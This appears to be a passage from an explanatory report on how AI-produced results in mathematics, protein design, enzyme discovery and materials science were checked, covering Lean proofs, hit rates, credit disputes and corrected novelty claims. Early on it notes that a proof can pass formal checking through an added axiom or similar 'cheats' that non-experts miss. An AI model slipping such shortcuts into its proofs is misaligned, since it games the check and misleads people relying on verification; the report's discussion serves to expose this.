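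A third risk is an extra axiom in the proof, which could be as strong as the theorem itself. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists this among the "cheats" that readers without Lean expertise may struggle to detect, and announces a public registry of Lean-verified results to help such readers. Large proofs can also be hard to check. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he refused to vouch for it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

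Proofs without a formal check remain much less certain. OpenAI has retracted three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence, since three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence. It describes a system in which one AI component flags possible errors in a written proof and another judges whether each is real and serious. The system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, though a mistake in a paper does not necessarily make its theorem false.

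AI reviewers of this kind are much noisier than Lean. Nie and colleagues tested their system on research-level problems, deliberately using weak models. When they allowed it to reject 5% of valid proofs, its best version still passed about 38% of invalid ones.

### The Erdős problems in October 2025

The best-known inflated claim about AI mathematics was about whether solutions were new. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, along with any published solutions. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made "significant partial progress" on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them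 had been open for decades.

Bloom replied that Weil's description of the ten problems as "previously unsolved" was "a dramatic misrepresentation". The description was false because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them. Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate, since "open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* reports that Bloom corrected Weil shortly after Weil's post. The AI critic Gary Marcus writes that mathematicians and AI researchers were objecting within hours, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The next day Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar claim, deleted his post and said that people had misunderstood it. Weil also deleted his post.

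This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. GPT-5 had supplied the references, so anyone at OpenAI could have opened the papers and seen that the problems were solved, or asked Bloom. Because the claim was easy to check, it lasted only about a day, but a senior executive still made it. Novelty is not always so easy to check. The person who maintains the list had missed these papers, and they might have stayed unnoticed without GPT-5's search. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, dismissed the model as having scraped answers off the internet, which undersells a literature search that found papers a specialist had missed.

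OpenAI handled its next major Erdős result more carefully. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026 OpenAI announced an infinite family of better arrangements in *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. By then, outside mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper, with Bloom among its nine authors.

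### The proofs of autumn 2026

OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a result that Kalai reported in November 2026 and that shows formal checking in its simplest form. The original Hirsch conjecture held that a polytope (a bounded polyhedron) with *n* flat faces in *d* dimensions has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*. Francisco Santos disproved it in 2012 with a counterexample in 43 dimensions, and the smallest known counterexample now has 19, according to Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4*. Those counterexamples left open whether the diameter has some polynomial bound, and the model proved that it does not.

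On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, holds that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge's proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct.

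They had checked four things:

- **The statement.** Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib 16 months earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to suit the proof.
- **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof.
- **The match between them.** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that.
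- **The proof itself.** Several independent checkers accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof can be checked quickly. The checker nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Some older checker versions gave no verdict because they could not handle one construction in the proof, but none rejected it. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most laptops have, but machines with that much are easy to rent.

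Readers could check Alpöge's proof by running a program, but they had to judge a rival proof partly by who was vouching for it. Hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that mathematicians were still working through it four days later. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) thought Vakil's post was a bad idea because it implied an endorsement from the society's president.

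The Yang–Mills proof took longer to confirm because its formal statement was new. Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used its quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced a proof on October 26, 2026, and sent it to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians led by David Gross. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were still comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

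Their statement of November 25 explains why. A computer can settle whether the proof is valid, so the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", the one point that Lean could not check. OpenAI's first formal theorem fell slightly short of its announcement because it was too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues therefore devised stronger tests, which the submission passed, showing that OpenAI had proved the result.

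The proof covers half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half is to prove a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI had also submitted other material, and the committee released all of it on November 25, marking each item as unassessed.

Axiom Math used AI to check the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that people had already proved. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry, and its human proof fills about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom reported that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Specialists had relied on some of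 these arguments for decades, so the machine check removed doubt about human work.

The statement of Axiom's theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code to define its objects, including the exceptional "sporadic" groups, and Buzzard knew of nobody who had carefully checked those definitions. He thinks the best evidence for them is that Axiom's proof works, since leaving a real group off the list would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But the proof might still work if a definition were too broad, because that would make the theorem easier. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but warn that rushing it would probably cause lasting damage.

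### Who deserves the credit

Another Millennium Prize problem had already caused a public dispute over credit. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had found a flow that breaks down when an outside force acts on it, and released a Lean proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, partly with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reported their complaint that their work might have influenced the model's output without attribution. The same day, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied any link to other research.

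Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and the sharing of understanding. The letter did not settle the complaint. Outsiders have no good way to do so, because OpenAI holds the records of the model's training data and of the material it had access to while working on the problem. The Lean proof does not show where the central idea came from. In November the two mathematicians announced a stronger solution of their own.

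According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), mathematicians were using Lean as a time-stamp to claim credit for a theorem before writing a proof that others could follow. Buckmaster had held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it. Waiting for formal verification discourages false claims, but it can also delay correct ones, which matters when a competitor can produce a formal proof within days.

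The Yang–Mills committee, Douglas and colleagues, reached a firmer conclusion on credit, finding that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which its construction rests. Specialists can check this kind of claim by comparing a proof with the published literature, though it takes them weeks. Similarly, Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the unit distance proof relies crucially on ideas that "may, at least in retrospect" belong to several earlier groups of mathematicians. All mathematics builds on earlier work, so this does not make the result less new, but it does mean that experts need to assess any claim about the AI's originality even after everyone accepts the proof.

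The division of labour between the AI and its users is even harder to establish. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, while its system generated the mathematical arguments. Readers have to take this on trust. Persiflage could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in using AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power, but guessed that both contributed.

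### Proofs that nobody has understood

Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so they cared less about the answer than about the ideas a proof would need. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. It is still unknown whether Alpöge's proof contains anything like that. Four days after the release, Williams wrote that the proof's length and rough state made it impossible to say.

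Alpöge did not publish an explanation in ordinary language. He first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he admitted that the figure was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspected that most of them were unnecessary. Nobody else had seen the written version, so nobody else could have corrected the number.

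Alon and colleagues turned the AI's argument for the unit distance problem into a short proof that people can read, and each added their own view of what it meant for the field. Williams expects mathematicians to spend months studying the Riemann proof to understand how it works.

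## Designed protein binders and a new enzyme system from Anthropic

Anthropic announced two biology results five weeks apart, in August and September 2026. In the first, its Claude models designed small proteins that stick to chosen targets. In the second, Claude found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. The company had much the same reasons to impress people both times, so the two results can be used to compare an easier check with a harder one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), most recent AI discoveries came in areas where verification is relatively fast, and results in the life sciences are more complex and expensive to check. Even so, two outside laboratories could test the designed proteins within weeks, whereas nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does.

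### How laboratories measure binding

A *binder* is a protein that attaches to one target molecule and, ideally, to nothing else. Most antibody drugs for cancer are binders, and so are the reagents in a pregnancy test. Anthropic asked Claude to design *minibinders*, in this case chains of 50 to 120 amino acids, from scratch instead of adapting them from natural proteins.

Biologists express binding strength as a dissociation constant, *K*<sub>D</sub>, the concentration of target at which half the binder molecules hold a target molecule. At a target concentration *C*, the share of binders holding a target is *C*/(*C* + *K*<sub>D</sub>), so a lower *K*<sub>D</sub> means stronger binding. At 10 nanomolar (nM), 72% of binders with a *K*<sub>D</sub> of 3.9 nM hold a target, compared with 18% of binders with a *K*<sub>D</sub> of 45 nM. Anthropic counts a *K*<sub>D</sub> below 10 nM as high affinity.

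To measure this, a laboratory fixes copies of the design to a thin metal film, pumps liquid containing the target across it, and shines light on the film. Target molecules that stick to the design change how the film reflects the light, an effect called surface plasmon resonance. For simple one-to-one binding, the signal *R* follows the equation:

d*R*/d*t* = *k*<sub>on</sub>*C*(*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*) − *k*<sub>off</sub>*R*

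Here *k*<sub>on</sub> is the rate at which targets attach, *k*<sub>off</sub> is the rate at which they detach, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the signal when every design is bound to a target. The signal rises in a curve and then levels off. When the laboratory switches to plain liquid, *C* drops to zero and the signal decays at the rate *k*<sub>off</sub>. Fitting the equation at several concentrations gives both rates, and *K*<sub>D</sub> is *k*<sub>off</sub>/*k*<sub>on</sub>.

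Some signals look like binding but have another cause. A slight difference between two liquids can change the reflection, which makes the signal jump and drop in a square step. A sticky target may attach to the film itself. Analysts look for a response that grows with concentration, curves towards a plateau and fades during washing, and may test the design against an unrelated protein. One design against a Nipah virus protein passed a laboratory's standard quality check, but its signals were square steps that also appeared with the unrelated protein, so Anthropic labelled it a non-binder.

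Anthropic hired two companies to test the proteins. Adaptyv, in Switzerland, made them without living cells, while Twist Bioscience, in California, made them in human cells, attached to part of an antibody. Anthropic shuffled the sequences and did not tell the companies which model had produced each one or how highly Claude had ranked it. Neither company saw the other's data. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* gives the time for its 1,260 designs as less than three weeks. It calls all 1,260 "protein binders", although most did not bind.

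*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), the technical report on the campaign, gives an idea of how noisy the check is. The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most designs fail. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71. A binding assay is much quicker than a clinical trial, but two good laboratories can still disagree about the result.

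### How many designs bound

Claude delivered 1,440 designs against 16 targets, and 354 of them bound. Anthropic's overall hit rate of 27% is based on 1,320 designs, because it excludes the 120 made for one target, the mature form of a muscle-growth regulator called GDF-8. That protein clumped together and stuck to the sensors at both laboratories, so neither could tell whether any of the designs worked. Excluding them is therefore the right way to calculate the hit rate, and counting all 120 as failures would lower it only to 25%.

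Anthropic's rule for counting binders left more room for bias, because Anthropic wrote it after both laboratories' results had come in. Adaptyv had classified 336 designs as binders. Anthropic's rule, which combined both laboratories' data, removed one of these and added 19 others. In a study with noisier data, a rule written that late could change the conclusion. Here, two other ways of counting also put the rate at about a quarter. Adaptyv's count alone gives 25.5%. Many designs were variants of the same backbone, or overall shape, and counting only the top-ranked design for each of 809 backbones gives 200 binders, or 24.7%. Anthropic also released the measurements so that anyone can apply a different rule.

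The hit rate varied widely between targets. Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 measurable targets, although Shanehsazzadeh calls the success marginal for two of them. Three targets, the receptors TREM2 and IL-7Rα and the growth factor VEGF-A, accounted for 175 of the 354 binders. The hit rate on the other twelve was 17%. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, from *E. coli*, bound to it. A known binder did attach to that target in Adaptyv's test, so a faulty assay does not explain the lack of hits.

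The most surprising success was against TNFα, the inflammatory protein that the drug Humira blocks. Researchers had reported no binders from several earlier attempts to design them from scratch, but 12 of Claude's 150 designs bound. All 12 came from Opus 4.8 and none from Mythos Preview, which did better overall. Each campaign ran only once, so this split may reflect luck or the choice of design tools more than any difference between the models.

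### The comparison with human experts

Anthropic announced that Claude could design binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts", but its technical report does not support this. Shanehsazzadeh writes that Anthropic ran no matched campaign by human experts, and explicitly declines to claim that Claude's designs beat what an expert could get from the same tools and budget.

The announcement instead offers a baseline, a typical hit rate of 10% to 15%, which Anthropic calculated from Adaptyv's public database, Proteinbase. It also describes the two largest public collections, which hold about 770 binders among 5,700 designs, or 13.5%. But those designs were for a different mix of 40 targets, and the target affects the hit rate more than the designer's method does. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa*, which presents one of the specialist design tools that Claude used, reports hit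 rates of up to 63.5%. Both that figure and Claude's 80% on TREM2 are best cases. Another automated project using Proteina-Complexa had 9 binders among 10 designs for TREM2. Claude's results were similar, with 10, 9 and 10 binders among the ten top-ranked designs from each of its three campaigns.

A fairer comparison comes from six targets for which Adaptyv had run open design competitions, testing the entries in the same laboratory. Shanehsazzadeh counts only the entries that, like Claude's, were small proteins designed from scratch:

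| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

The first four differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the last two could easily be. The entrants included non-experts, so beating their average doesn't show that Claude matches a leading specialist. Claude's reading list also included reports or results from four of the competitions, all except latent GDF-8 and 15-PGDH. Anthropic had picked those two targets partly to test Claude without recorded successes to draw on. Claude did no better than the field on 15-PGDH. It did better on latent GDF-8, but that test had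 no control proteins. The main public archive of protein structures had no close match for 98% of Claude's designs, so Claude was not copying old answers, but reading about earlier attempts could still have helped it choose which part of a target to aim for.

People who described these results tended to pick the most flattering numbers. For RBX1, a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins, Anthropic's announcement compares a 40% hit rate with 3.7% for the competition. The 40% is from the best of three campaigns, which together reached 31%. Adaptyv, which sells this kind of testing, wrote that Claude surpassed the hit rates of all its competitions and did more than three times better on 15-PGDH. The threefold improvement comes from one binder out of 30, compared with one out of 106. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* pointed out that the main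 numbers were Anthropic's own, but its headline also said Claude beat human experts on some targets.

One comparison with a specific human design does favor Claude. Adaptyv remade the winning entry from the RBX1 competition and measured it alongside Claude's designs. Claude's top-ranked design had a *K*<sub>D</sub> of 3.9 nM, and the winner had one of 45 nM. The winner measured 26 nM in the original competition, so results for the same protein can vary nearly twofold between tests, but that variation is far smaller than the gap between the two designs.

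Testing the claim about leading experts would not be especially hard. Anthropic could give specialists the same targets, tools and computing budget as Claude, then send all the designs to the laboratories unlabelled, much as blind contests in protein structure prediction do. Each of Claude's single-target campaigns had $10,000 for computing, and the assays take weeks. Nobody had tested the overstated claim, although a test was affordable.

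### How much of the design work Claude did

Claude worked from a prompt of about 16,000 words. Roughly a third was scientific guidance, such as which design tools to consider and how to score candidates. The rest explained how to manage a long project by pacing the budget, delegating to other copies of Claude and verifying results. Anthropic's staff revised those management instructions over several test campaigns until Claude could reliably work for 24 to 48 hours, then left them unchanged for the real campaigns.

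From there Claude researched each target, chose which part of its surface to aim at, installed the software, generated and improved candidates, and ranked the best 30. People approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions, but made no design decisions. Staff selected only one set of designs, an extra 30 for TNFα, which they picked from Claude's candidates by a fixed rule.

Open-source specialist models produced the protein shapes and sequences. Claude ran these models well, which normally takes a computational expert days or weeks. Its ranking of the designs was useful, with 49% of first-ranked designs binding, but it identified binders no better than the confidence score that the prompt had told it to rely on. There is therefore strong evidence that Claude can operate other people's tools, but weaker evidence that it can exercise scientific judgement beyond its written instructions.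 Anthropic published those instructions, so outsiders can judge how much expertise the company supplied.

### Binding is not biological function

A protein can stick to a toxin without stopping it from doing harm. Nobody tested whether any of the 354 binders changed what its target does. Nobody determined the structure of a design attached to its target either, so every picture of the two together is a prediction. Anthropic was candid about this in its announcement, noting that minibinders are not a standard kind of drug and that for the standard kinds a strong binder is only the first step. Adaptyv lists what comes after binding: a form that manufacturers can produce, an effect in living cells, tests in more realistic tissue models, and finally safety and benefit in patients.

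Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes an October follow-up on targets with a more obvious medical use. An internal research model worked from an initial prompt and four later ones, written with the investment research firm Citrini Research. Adaptyv and Twist tested 211 designs. According to InternetUA's *Шанс на порятунок* (2026), a design passed only if it bound at both laboratories, reached a set strength and showed no detectable binding to an unrelated human protein. Seventeen designs (8%) passed, but none of those meant to bind several toxins at once did. This rate is not comparable with August's 27%, because in August a design could count as a binder on one laboratory's evidence.

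Even the tougher standard covered only binding. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that any of the 17 binders neutralises venom.

### The search for a new enzyme system

The September announcement was about an enzyme system that Claude found in nature. Cells normally copy DNA into RNA. A *reverse transcriptase* is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and biologists use these enzymes in many laboratory methods. Bacteria have several kinds, and the genes for them are often next to genes for a partner protein and for RNA that the enzyme works with.

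The new system also resembles CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses. A CRISPR array is a row of identical short DNA sequences, separated by fragments of DNA from viruses that the bacterium's ancestors encountered. The cell copies the array into short RNAs, and each RNA guides a protein to matching viral DNA. Scientists turned this into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guides.

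In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude survey reverse transcriptases across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. They say they tried a language model because ordinary software sorts genes by features specified in advance and so misses unexpected ones. Human experts notice unexpected features but cannot read billions of sequences.

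The search began with a single prompt asking for interesting new reverse transcriptases. 张 (2026) recounts in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* that about 950 Claude agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They narrowed nearly 200,000 of the enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems, then concentrated on 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The agent compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and referred the case to people for review.

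Anthropic named the system ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases". It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene of unknown function, and an array of repeating units, each about 200 DNA letters long.

The enzyme search produced one striking example and no hit rate, whereas the binder campaign tested everything Claude delivered. A survey of 200,000 enzymes will turn up some strange-looking neighbours by chance, so the pattern alone was limited evidence that the parts work together.

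### What the laboratory confirmed

Anthropic's scientists then ran experiments in a laboratory the company had opened that spring. Yoon and colleagues found that when the phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the array is highly active and its RNA appears as separate units, so the repeats are unlikely to be inert debris. The team thinks this suggests that a set of different RNAs directs an enzyme, as guide RNAs direct the proteins in CRISPR.

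That interpretation goes well beyond the measurement. Detecting the RNAs does not show that the enzyme copies them into DNA, that they guide anything, or what the partner protein contributes. 张 lists these as questions for later experiments and adds that ART's resemblance to CRISPR does not show that ART can edit genes. In a version of the announcement updated on October 28, Anthropic still describes the system's function as unknown.

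Research on similar enzymes suggests how long an answer could take. In 2024 the biotechnology news magazine GEN reported on a bacterial reverse transcriptase from a group that Feng Zhang's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had identified four years earlier. A team led by the graduate student Stephen Tang showed that the enzyme binds to and copies RNA from a neighbouring stretch of DNA. Phage infection increases the number of copies and triggers production of a second DNA strand. Comparable experiments on ART would have to show what its enzyme makes and what happens to a cell or phage without it.

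Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, reviewed Anthropic's material. He called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to a biological discovery and thought that RNA repeat arrays of this kind deserved closer study. His opinion carries weight on whether ART is interesting, but it does not settle what ART does or who noticed it first.

Anthropic said plainly that it did not know ART's function, but encouraged readers to expect a lot from it. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) opens with the enzymes that launched the biotechnology industry, the enzyme used to copy DNA in PCR, and CRISPR, all of which began as oddities in nature. The list leaves out oddities that led nowhere. Some journalists kept the caveat, including Constantin (2026) in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Others dropped it, including 新智元, whose *Claude发现神秘DNA系统！狂烧2.1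 亿Token挖出「上帝手术刀」* put "God's scalpel", a nickname for CRISPR, in its headline and credited ART with features for cutting, copying and pasting DNA. 张's more careful report attributes that ability to a few other systems that combine CRISPR with reverse transcription.

Anthropic hedged about ART's importance but overstated the comparison between Claude and human protein designers, even though ART's importance is much harder to establish. This fits poorly with a simple version of the hypothesis, in which harder checks lead to more inflation. Part of the reason may be that it is easy to admit not knowing what a newly found enzyme does, whereas a hit rate invites comparison with other people's hit rates.

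### Who found ART first

The dispute that followed was about whether the discovery was new and how independently Claude had worked. Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group already knew of the system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports him saying that the team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he had described the pattern in unpublished doctoral work. By October, CNN had covered the disagreement in Hunt's *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why* (2026).

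If Mestre is right, ART had already appeared in unpublished doctoral work, which a literature search could not have turned up, unlike the old Erdős solutions. Calling ART "novel" was therefore reasonable, given what Anthropic could have known from published work. The enzyme itself was less surprising than the array beside it. According to 新智元, researchers had come across the phage enzyme before and passed over it.

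Biologists had already linked reverse transcriptases to repeated DNA. The October 2025 preprint *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* describes a bacterial defence system called DRT10, in which the enzyme uses an RNA to make DNA with a repeating sequence. In ART the repeats are already in the phage's genome, so the discoveries differ, but a specialist would have had reason to investigate repeats near such an enzyme.

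The other objection is more serious for anyone using ART as evidence of what AI can do. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched that work. If the team's conversations had entered the model's training data, Claude might have been repeating a human discovery, which would be a form of data leakage.

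There is decent evidence that Claude could have found ART without such help. According to Yoon and colleagues, the session transcripts show the agent recognising the repeats while reading the DNA itself. The team also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA in general. Anyone who looks at the right stretch of sequence can see a row of repeats, so two groups could easily notice it separately. But the transcripts record only what the model wrote during the search, so they cannot rule out that earlier training made this pattern seem more worth pursuing than the thousands of others the agents saw.

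Outsiders can also check one of the two objections more easily than the other. Dated drafts, laboratory notebooks and sequence files could establish what the Copenhagen group knew and when. To check whether that knowledge reached the model, outsiders would need Anthropic's records of its training data, just as they needed OpenAI's records in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof.

Even without leakage, the work was a collaboration. Claude searched, selected and proposed an interpretation, while people chose the enzyme family, reviewed the candidates and did all the laboratory work. Anthropic's phrase "autonomously discovered" fits Claude's search much better than the whole project. In the October 28 version, a month after Mestre's objection became public, the company still credited Claude with the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

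## New materials from GNoME and the A-Lab

In November 2023, *Nature* published two papers about using AI to find new inorganic crystals. One presented GNoME, a Google DeepMind model that had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. The other presented the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, which its builders credited with making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists soon disputed both papers. In January 2026 *Nature* corrected the A-Lab paper, which no longer claims that the compounds were new to science.

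A new crystal is harder to check than a protein binder. A chemist can make and measure a powder within days, but someone then has to interpret the measurement, and two different crystals can give almost the same result.

### How researchers compute stability

Atoms tend to settle into whichever combination of compounds has the lowest energy. Researchers therefore predict whether a proposed crystal could exist by comparing its energy with that of competing compounds. They usually compute these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave in a material.

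Suppose the pure elements A and B have an energy of zero and form one known compound, AB, at −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A proposed compound, A₃B, could break up into AB and leftover A. That mixture has two atoms at −1.0 for every two at 0, so it averages −0.5 eV per atom. If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −0.6, the compound is stable by 0.1 eV, or 100 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom. If DFT gives −0.45, A₃B will tend to break up. On a graph of energy against composition, the lines joining the stable compounds form the *convex hull*, and a compound's distance from the hull measures its stability.

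GNoME's 2.2 million structures were stable compared with those in the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals. Far fewer are stable when the new structures are also compared with one another. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) gives 384,870 as the number in GNoME's database of stable structures.

These calculations describe crystals at absolute zero. In a furnace, the most stable arrangement of atoms is the one with the lowest free energy, *E* − *TS*, where *E* is the energy, *T* is the temperature and *S* is the entropy, which grows with the number of ways the atoms can be arranged. Two metals of similar size and charge can often swap places without raising the energy much. Random arrangements vastly outnumber orderly ones, so disorder becomes more likely as the temperature rises.

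A crystal is *compositionally disordered* when different elements share the same positions at random. DFT cannot easily represent a position that is 75% magnesium and 25% nickel, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. If chemists know a compound only in its disordered form, its ordered version can therefore look like a new discovery.

### How X-ray diffraction identifies a powder

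The usual way to identify a crystalline powder is to shine X-rays on it and record the angles at which it scatters them strongly. Layers of atoms a distance *d* apart produce a peak at the angle 2θ when λ = 2*d* sin θ, where λ is the wavelength. The peak positions give the size and symmetry of the crystal's repeating unit, and the peak heights depend on the types and positions of the atoms within it.

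Chemists then test a proposed structure by *Rietveld refinement*. Software calculates the pattern the structure should produce and adjusts details such as the size of the repeating unit until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good match does not prove that the structure is right, because a different structure may match just as well.

Ordered and disordered versions of a compound are especially easy to confuse. Ordering may add a few weak peaks to the X-ray pattern or slightly change the heights of existing ones. X-rays scatter from electrons, so the pattern may not reveal whether two elements with similar numbers of electrons are ordered. Neutron diffraction can often tell such elements apart, but it requires a reactor or a particle accelerator.

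### The A-Lab's claim

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the A-Lab's original paper, describes a largely automated cycle. The researchers chose 58 compounds that the Materials Project predicted to be stable or nearly so, and cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's data. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and took an eight-minute X-ray scan of each product. Software then estimated what the product contained. If the target made up less than half of it, another algorithm proposed a new recipe.

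The team reported success with 41 of the 58 targets, or 71%, after 355 experiments. It also said that 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports "to the best of our knowledge", and described the pace as more than two new materials a day.

The team based its novelty claim on an automated filter. The filter kept compounds that the Materials Project marked as "theoretical", meaning they did not appear in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals, and then removed any whose composition appeared in a handbook or in a dataset extracted from about 24,000 papers. It could easily fail to exclude known disordered compounds, because the Materials Project has no disordered entries to match with those in the ICSD.

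The software that interpreted the X-ray patterns was also trained on little data. According to the paper's supplement, now under the corrected title, the team trained its refinement program on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two others. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) explains that the program was rewarded for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. But a low mismatch is a poor guide to whether a known compound would fit just as well, which is the main question here.

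### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on social media soon after the paper appeared. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him and proposed a fuller analysis. In the resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

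They examined 43 compounds: the original 41 and two more that the A-Lab's staff had obtained by hand. In seven of these, the target made up less than half of the product. Among the remaining 36, they found four kinds of error:

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
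| Nothing showed that the metals were ordered, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature as predicted | 3 |

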